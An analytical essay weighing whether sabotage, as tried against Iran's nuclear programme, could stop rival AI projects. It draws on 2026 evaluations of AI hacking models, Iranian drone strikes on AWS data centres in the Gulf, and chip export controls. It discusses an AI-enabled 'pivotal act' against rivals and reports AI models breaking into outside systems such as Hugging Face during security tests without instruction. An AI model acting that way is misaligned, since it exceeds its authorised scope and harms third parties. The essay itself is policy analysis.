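The attackers had almost everything in their favour. They faced one programme in one country, inspectors had spent two decades mapping it, and by June 2025 Israel could fly over Iran with little opposition. The strikes affected nine of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, counting a plant at Isfahan that inspectors had not visited. Most of the others were research reactors, laboratories or power stations, which the attackers had less reason to bomb. The strikes hit every enrichment plant the attackers knew to be operating, but they may have missed the most important targets, a few hundred kilograms of uranium and possibly another enrichment plant.

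The delays were short compared with the length of the campaign. Even the highest official estimates, two years for Stuxnet and two for the June strikes, add up to only four years out of about 17. The later intelligence estimate put the delay from the June strikes at around six months. Iran also built more and better centrifuges in the meantime, and it was much closer to a bomb just before the 2025 strikes than in 2009.

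The best argument for the campaign is that Iran still doesn't have a bomb. It could have built one years ago if nobody had interfered, and its leaders may have stopped short because they feared an attack. But they may also have had other reasons, such as keeping the option as a bargaining tool. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran's organised weapons programme took place before the end of 2003, earlier than any of these attacks. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told the New York Times that "the capability is largely still there". If so, whether Iran builds a bomb depends more on what its leaders want than on what the attacks destroyed, and the war has hardly reduced their desire for one.

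Outsiders could see less of Iran's nuclear programme at nearly every step. Inspectors saw the most when Iran had agreed to let them in, less after the United States left the agreement and Iran cut their access, and almost nothing after the bombing. The attackers still have satellites and spies, which have given them enough information to kill senior officials at home but not enough to account for the uranium.

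Iran's retaliation escalated slowly. It answered Stuxnet mildly, with hacking that American officials linked to attacks on banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco. In June 2025 it fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, a smaller number at an American base in Qatar. Iran went much further in the 2026 war. It struck Dimona, the site of Israel's nuclear centre, which Iranian state television called retaliation for an attack on Natanz, according to Reuters. It also hit commercial data centres in the Gulf and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's main oil routes. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described the conflict as draining American military stocks and political support.

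The two governments had other quarrels with Iran, so its nuclear programme was not the only cause of the war. But neither side had planned in 2009 for a dispute over one technology to escalate from a computer worm that killed nobody to a war that killed a head of state.

### Stopping an AI project instead

Some parts of an AI project would be easier to attack than Iran's nuclear programme. Fordow was small enough to fit inside a mountain, but leading AI companies train their models in enormous data centres that stand above ground and can use as much electricity as a city. An attacker could also cut the power or the cooling without touching the chips. Iran could make centrifuges in ordinary workshops, while only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a project that lost 100,000 of them might wait a long time for replacements.

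A finished model is much harder to destroy than uranium. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The company that owns it can keep copies in ten countries, whereas Iran could move its uranium but not copy it. After an attack, the company would need only chips to run a surviving copy, and it could rent those or borrow them from a friendly government.

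Targets would also be harder to identify. Enrichment plants have a recognisable purpose, and inspectors had counted Iran's centrifuges for years. But the chips that train a dangerous model may serve hospitals and banks at other times, and no inspectors have surveyed the world's AI projects. An attacker would start out knowing less about its rivals than Israel knew about Iran, and would have to stop many of them. AI that is better at hacking might help, at least until the rivals used the same tools to find and fix their own weaknesses.

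Delays like these also look less useful against AI projects. A six-month setback is useful against a country that may not have decided to build a bomb. In AI, six months is slightly less than the average American lead over China, which is seven months, and models change greatly within a year. Iran could also hold its enrichment at 60% for years and get some diplomatic benefit from going no further. An AI company has no similar reason to stop, because each better model earns it more money.

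The greatest difference between Iran and China is that Iran could hurt Israel and the United States but not destroy them. They could therefore try a worm, then assassinations, then bombs, and bomb again a year later. If each attack delays the project by only months, the method depends on being able to repeat it, and against China every attack would risk nuclear war.

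## Claude Mythos and a short lead in hacking ability, 2026

The makers of Stuxnet designed it for a single plant after closely studying its machinery. Software sabotage would be a far greater threat to AI projects if an AI could do most of that work cheaply and against many targets at once. In 2026 AI came much closer to being able to do this, and for a few weeks one company seemed to be well ahead of everyone else.

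On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its skill at programming. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to crash or take over a computer), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human help. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

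Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Their task was to find and fix flaws before other AI developers caught up. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of use. In October, it opened its strongest models to a wider range of vetted security professionals.

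A company planning a pivotal act would instead have kept the flaws secret, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once the target has fixed it. Anthropic's partners included Google, a competitor. Mythos also found flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so the fixes protect Chinese data centres too if their engineers install them. But Anthropic did argue that such hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

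### The 32-step test

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced models before and after their release. Its main test of Mythos was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

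The simulated company had no security staff, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A saboteur's chances depend heavily on whether defenders notice and respond to failed attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of getting through at least once, but the chance stays at 30% if the defenders shut the attacker out after the first failure. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in.

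The institute also tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability under the institute's usual limits. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos then did much better than either trend predicted. The test could no longer measure it properly, because the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and Mythos succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks longer than eight hours.

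If the length of these tasks doubles every 4.7 months, a developer seven months ahead can automate tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival can, while one three weeks ahead can automate tasks only 11% longer. Mythos was above the trend, so its advantage in April was larger than this, but OpenAI's next model was above the trend too.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after 23 days. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos, and outperformed it on a range of shorter exercises.

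Mythos may have kept a small advantage. In later tests, a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. This is weak evidence, because two equally good models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's other simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The two announcements came twenty-three days apart, but the gap in ability may have been longer or shorter. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before April, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before the institute reported on it. It is clearer that Anthropic badly overestimated its lead, although it knew the field as well as almost anyone. A company deciding whether to attack its rivals would have to rely on the same kind of estimate.

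Chinese developers took longer. In July the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Those closed models were older than Mythos, however, and the institute warned that GLM-5.2's successors might not repeat the jump Mythos had made.

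In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said the model was almost as good at programming and security work as the best publicly available American ones, though at first only trusted partners could use it (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). By the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026). Anthropic was not a neutral judge, since it competes with Z.ai and also criticised the model's weak safeguards.

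Other Chinese models were further behind. NIST, the American standards agency, tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In one test, the model failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of attack, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. On 8 December the institute reported that this model, which anyone can download, had matched Claude Mythos 5, a later and slightly stronger relative of Mythos Preview. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a new simulated network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

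Anthropic's lead over China in hacking therefore lasted about four months if its description of GLM-5.3 is right, or up to eight months judging only by the institute's tests. That is close to Chinese AI's average overall lag of seven months.

### The next lead

By the time Kimi caught up with Mythos 5, OpenAI had moved ahead of both. The AI Security Institute had spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, which follows many standard security recommendations and, unlike the earlier networks, has no weakness planted for the model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had broken it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, as had Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5.

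*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive said his staff had expected the network to hold out much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off during the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Anthropic also had newer models than Mythos 5 by then, so OpenAI's lead may be smaller than it looks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still took the result seriously enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models during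 2027.

In eight months, the apparent leader in hacking changed from one American company to another, and a free Chinese model caught up with the first. Progress came in large jumps, but no developer stayed far ahead for long. The leader at any point would have had only weeks or months to plan and carry out an attack on all the others.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

If defenders fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, a lead in hacking is worth little. By June, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's public count of possible flaws had reached 37,966. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The rest were still unchecked,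 which Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes to a shortage of reviewers.

Fixing the flaws went even more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

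This makes the defenders look slower than they were. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The record was also incomplete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 open-source flaws by the end of November, though even that count left about seven in eight without a confirmed fix.

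Attackers don't seem to have used the flaws much. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. In early November the head of the NCSC said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

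Three weeks later the agency did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers were using already known weaknesses, and that AI, including cheap open models, had made these faster and less expensive to exploit.

These figures are mostly about criminals, who have little reason to use a rare flaw when an old one works. A state that wanted to disable its rivals' AI projects would save the best flaws it had found for the attack, so they wouldn't appear in the statistics until then.

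### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, made a good argument in September that AI helps attackers more than defenders, which Martin (2026) summarises in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because it either gets in or doesn't, while a defender's AI has no such clear signal. The defender's AI also works on systems that people are using, where a bad repair can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack would. A person therefore has to approve each important change, while the attacker can let its AI run without approval.

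The Glasswing figures fit this argument, since AI found tens of thousands of flaws that people then took months to check and repair. If this continues, software sabotage will become much more effective. A government that once needed a team of experts for each target could run thousands of attempts at once for a few hundred dollars each.

The opposing argument is that gradual progress warns everyone and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Its competitors can do the same with their own models, and a model three weeks behind will probably find most of the flaws the leader's model finds. AI companies also have far more money and staff than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, so OpenAI or Google could probably fix its own flaws faster than the slow repairs in Anthropic's public record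 suggest.

Both arguments can be right about different targets. A hospital or a small software project may stay vulnerable for years. A leading AI company with a model almost as good as the attacker's has a much better chance of defending itself. Chinese developers were somewhere in between in the spring and summer of 2026. Two American companies had Mythos-class models and the Chinese developers apparently had none, so that would have been the best time to sabotage them with AI.

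### From breaking in to stopping a project

Even GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record would not be enough for a pivotal act. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has a 5% chance of winning 12 runs in a row, so Astra's real success rate on this one network could be that low. At that rate, the chance of breaking into ten independent rivals is only 8%. Real companies also have people watching their networks. But an attacker could try again against any rival that didn't notice the first attempt.

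AI systems have already broken into real companies without being told to. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during security tests, in most cases using basic methods. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. None of these incidents was an attempt to put the victim out of business, which would have been harder.

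Suppose a company copies its models to a disconnected drive every two weeks and needs six weeks to clean and rebuild its network. An attack that wipes everything on the network would then delay the company by at most eight weeks, and later attacks would probably delay it less.

Physical damage or hidden sabotage of the kind Stuxnet did might cause longer delays. The institute's tests provide little evidence about either, because they measure whether a model can take control of a network. Nobody has published a test of how long an AI could keep a well-prepared company from working.

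Even the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Destroying every computer at Moonshot AI would delay the company's next model, but anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro could still use it.

Hacking may be more useful for the other half of Herd's plan, watching for new projects. An AI that can enter thousands of networks unnoticed could tell its owner who is training what. But a project that discovers the intrusion has a strong reason to disconnect, and if it did, the owner would know less about it than before.

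### The reaction in Washington and Beijing

The American government soon treated Mythos as a matter of national security. Axios repeats a report that by late April the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access. In June the government used export controls to order the company to bar foreign nationals from the model. This roughly fits Herd's prediction that governments would take charge of powerful AI without needing to build it.

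China wanted its own version of Mythos. In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not let the United States alone possess (Shen, 2026, *Mutually assured disruption?*). At about the same time, his company unveiled what it described as China's version (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*). Zhou had a commercial reason to alarm people because he sells security software, but in September China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, also named Mythos and a version of GPT-5.5 as threats to the country's infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

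Chen was alarmed by what the two models could do, even though Anthropic had announced its model openly and given it to defenders. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. If China had discovered such a model inside the network of one of its own AI companies, rather than through a public announcement, its leaders would have had to decide quickly whether the intrusion was spying or the start of an attack.

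## Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026

Flying an armed drone into a data centre is a cruder way to stop it than hacking. Iran did this on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing the country. Its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, nobody had used physical weapons against a public cloud service before.

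### From one day to more than six months

The drones did much of their damage indirectly. 404 Media reported at the time that something had hit the first UAE site and started a fire, and that firefighters had shut off both the power supply and the generators. AWS's status posts, preserved in the outage tracker Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describe structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out that data centres are protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles.

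AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore power in Bahrain. Three weeks later, drone activity disrupted its operations there again, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations*. On 1 April Bahraini firefighters put out a fire at a company site after another Iranian attack, and Noon Post reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for targeting Amazon. At some point that month, all of AWS's services in Bahrain were offline. By 30 April AWS had stopped billing customers in both countries and warned that repairs would take several more months.

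On 21 July the Revolutionary Guard announced that it had destroyed Amazon's main data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim, and neither Amazon nor the American or Bahraini government confirmed it. Amazon's Bahrain services had already been down for months, so their continued outage did not show whether the attack had succeeded.

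On 15 September AWS admitted that it had permanently lost any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three groups of buildings in the UAE (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two groups, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS has not disclosed how much data its customers lost.

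Six and a half months is a poor measure of how much disruption a few drones can cause, because AWS had to plan its repairs during a war, Iran attacked Bahrain more than once, and the company had less reason to hurry after most of its customers had left. If the cruise missiles did hit in July, they may also have destroyed data that AWS could still have saved.

### Why nearby copies did not always help

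AWS divides each region, such as Bahrain or the UAE, into at least three availability zones. These are separate groups of buildings up to 100 kilometres apart, so that a flood or earthquake is unlikely to disable two of them. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing in a given year and failures were independent, three zones would all fail in the same year about once in a million years.

In a war, zone failures are not independent, because an enemy who can reach one zone can probably reach another on the same day. The day before the drones hit AWS, Iran fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the UAE, according to UAE defence ministry figures reported by Baxtel.

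AWS's main storage service keeps copies of data in at least three zones by default and can survive the loss of one. In the UAE, it kept working normally after one zone lost power but began to fail when a second zone lost power too, as webhosting.today (2026) explains. A few days later, the service was getting better at accepting new data but still couldn't reliably return data customers had already stored, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*.

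The permanent losses in the UAE have so far affected only data that customers kept in a single zone. In Bahrain, even copies in several zones did not protect customers' data, so they needed another copy outside the country. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* quotes AWS as saying that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

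### Where the work went

By 3 March AWS was advising customers to move to its regions in the United States, Europe or Asia, and it gave priority to restoring the tools they needed to copy their data out. It also changed its storage software to run on the equipment that still worked. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that by September most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

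Some computing work is harder to move abroad because governments may require banks or hospitals to keep their data inside the country. RUSI's analysts ask whether such laws are flexible enough to let essential services move in an emergency.

Amazon's own business hardly suffered. It took in $42.2 billion from cloud services between April and June, a record annual rate, even though it did not bill customers in the two damaged regions for at least two of those three months. Haranas also reports that Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure. A few weeks before AWS admitted the data loss, Amazon announced a $6 billion data centre campus in Louisiana.

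### Whether the sites trained frontier models

There is no sign that the drones interrupted the training of a leading AI model. AWS had opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022 for general computing, and people noticed the disruption in payments, banking and other everyday services.

The Gulf's most ambitious AI data centre is Stargate UAE, a separate project under construction in Abu Dhabi. It is supposed to give OpenAI and others a gigawatt of computing, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put its working capacity at zero in November 2026 and forecast the first 200 megawatts for December. That forecast relies on satellite images from November 2025, before the war, so it may be too optimistic.

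In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not publicly known, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But Epoch AI tracks the construction in commercial satellite images, so Iran may not have needed spies to find it.

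### What Iran could know about its targets

Finding a data centre is much easier than finding out what its computers are doing. The Revolutionary Guard told state media that the March strikes were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. Legal researchers cited by NDTV noted that the United States normally requires cloud companies to keep military data in the country or on its own bases, and they knew of no exception for the Gulf.

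RUSI's analysts suggest that Iran also wanted to hurt American companies, scare investors away from the Gulf states and make ordinary people there feel the effects of the war. They consider the UAE strikes very probably deliberate, since the drones were accurate enough to hit a building the size of a data centre. But data centres were a small part of the campaign. ACLED (2026), which collects data on conflicts, found that Iran and the groups it backs hit energy facilities most often, followed by airports and ports.

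Iran also had trouble judging the effect of its strikes. AWS does not publish where its customers' work runs, and customers can move that work to another country without any visible change to the building. After 3 March, AWS sent most of its updates on Bahrain directly to affected customers instead of posting them publicly.

Someone trying to stop a particular AI project would have the same difficulty, because satellite images can't show whether the company has moved its best model to rented chips on another continent.

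### Retaliation on both sides

The United States was already bombing Iran, so it is hard to identify a military response to the attacks on Amazon. Noon Post repeats a Bloomberg report that American and Israeli forces struck two data centres in Tehran in the early weeks of the war, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guard. After the March strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of what Iran considered legitimate targets, including offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American companies.

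Iran described the July missile attack as retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power station under construction. It also called the Amazon site the "digital eye" of the American military command for the Middle East, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran*. Whatever the site was used for, Iran was now willing to answer an attack on a power station with an attack on a data centre. A government that sabotages a rival's AI project should therefore not expect the rival to limit its retaliation to AI.

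The UAE and Bahrain host American forces, but the United States and Israel launched the opening attack on Iran. Hitting Amazon's data centres in the Gulf let Iran hurt an American company without attacking American soil. This makes AI data centres abroad tempting targets. The American reaction is therefore also weak evidence of how the United States would respond to an attack on a data centre in Texas or Virginia.

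### Stalled plans and underground sites

The drone strikes may have delayed AI projects that they did not hit. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first part. OpenAI was to take about 20% of the capacity. By mid-September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, relays a Financial Times report from the same week that OpenAI had paused its plans to rent a huge data centre in the UAE after similar sites were damaged.

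OpenAI had told Reuters days earlier that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. It had also gone nine months without signing before the war began, so the strikes may not be the only reason for the delay. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that Iran had wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's plans and had failed. The September reports make it harder to believe that Iran failed, at least with OpenAI.

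Even so, a stalled project in Abu Dhabi does not necessarily slow AI down. Advanced chips are scarce, and if OpenAI does not use them in the Gulf, somebody will probably use them somewhere safer.

The UAE is meanwhile changing the design of the campus. The original plan put everything on a single 26-square-kilometre site. Sources told Reuters that the later stages will probably consist of many data centres spread across the country, some underground. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. They also plan drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, stronger concrete and more backup power and cooling. The first stage will go ahead roughly as planned, with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was on schedule and that it reviews the details continuously.

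If the UAE does all this, the next attacker will need more and better weapons. But an underground data centre is harder to protect than an underground store of uranium. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, so it needs large cooling equipment, some of which has to be at the surface. It also needs power lines from outside. An attacker could aim at these instead of the computers underground. And spreading the computers out would make it harder to train large models.

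### If the target had been an AI company

The Shahed drones Iran used cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will cost $7.6 billion. A single drone that starts a fire or cuts the power might put much of that capacity out of use for months, though it won't destroy all of it.

The delay to the company's work could be much shorter than the outage. Suppose it has five equal data centres and loses one for six months. If it can divide its work freely among the other four, it will do 4.8 months' worth of work in that time, so the attack sets it back by about five weeks. A company with only one data centre would lose the full six months unless it could rent another.

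A real AI company would be somewhere between these extremes. Amazon's customers could move easily because most needed only a small share of the computers in another region. A company training a frontier model may need 100,000 connected chips, and few data centres have that many to spare. Even if it had copied its work abroad, it might have to wait months for somewhere to continue training. It could free up chips by serving fewer customers, though this would cost it money. An attacker seeking the longest delay would target the few sites large enough for training, which Iran had no reason to do.

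Iran may also have been unusually willing to use force. It was already at war with the United States, where Amazon is based, and had little to gain from restraint while American and Israeli aircraft were bombing its cities. A government that used the same drones against a rival country's AI company in peacetime would be starting a war.

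## Monitoring AI chips: export controls and a draft treaty

Whoever disabled every rival project would still have to watch for new ones until AI was made safe. The chip factories and engineers would remain, and people who had never run an AI project might start one.

Chip factories are the easiest thing to monitor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The chips are harder to track because a very valuable shipment can fit in a van. Data centres are easier to detect because they are large and use a lot of electricity, but this advantage shrinks if an operator splits one into smaller sites. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries. A stolen model is a file, so monitoring factories and electricity use won't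 reveal that someone has copied it.

### Export controls since 2022

The United States has tried to control China's supply of AI chips without China's consent since October 2022, when it banned sales of the most powerful chips and of the equipment to make them. The original rule covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, responded by selling China the H800, a chip with slower data exchange. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the US government extended the ban to chips like the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates at about 15% of the speed of its H100 but still runs trained models well.

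American policy then changed direction several times. In its last days, President Biden's government limited chip sales to most of the world, but President Trump's government scrapped the limits before companies had to comply. Trump's government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Sales of Nvidia's best chips to China stayed banned, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much faster than the H20, if the American government received 25% of the revenue.

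Until recently a Chinese company could also rent banned chips in another country. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their users. Sellers also need more licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off restricted customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

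### How many chips got through

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that between 100,000 and one million H100s had been smuggled into China. More recently, SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, which is near or above the top of the earlier range.

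Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Members of Congress are examining whether American officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The uncertainty in these estimates may matter as much as their size. American companies designed these chips and kept sales records, yet the highest estimate of how many reached China is ten times the lowest. A project that had just sabotaged its rivals would need a far more accurate count, because even the lowest estimate is enough chips to fill one very large data centre.

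### The effect on Chinese AI

The export controls seem to have limited China's computing power substantially. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them, or about 5.5%, to China (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The Chinese figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and may also omit some smuggled chips.

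The effect on Chinese models is less clear. They have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If Chinese companies would have caught up without the controls, four years of controls have given the United States a seven-month lead. But they might have been behind anyway, or they might have been ahead, and there is no comparable record from before the controls. Having fewer chips has also given Chinese developers a strong reason to use them efficiently and to train on the outputs of American models.

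China retaliated only economically. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals. Both countries now observe what Tang calls a fragile truce on trade. This is a mild outcome for a four-year campaign against a nuclear power, and probably a much milder one than sabotage would have had. But the controls have also achieved much less than a pivotal act would need to, since Chinese developers never stopped.

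### Checking where a chip is

Sellers could catch smuggling much more easily if they could locate each chip after delivery. One method is to send the chip a message from a server at a known location and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting the key.

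Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for estimating a chip's location. A year later the Senate was still considering several bills on advanced chips, including one that would ask the Commerce Department to track the chips. Scher and colleagues think such software would catch private smugglers more easily than governments. Owners can refuse to install it, and a capable state could probably break the security of today's chips. They cite an estimate that developing protection that holds up against a state with much to lose if caught would take two to five years. Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, not what it is computing.

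### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, give their smuggling estimate in an appendix to a draft treaty. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

The draft's main limit is on training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, so the limit is below the level of leading models in 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would require approved methods and prior written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also ban further training runs above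 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on existing models.

Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are, so each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass that upper limit in under three hours.

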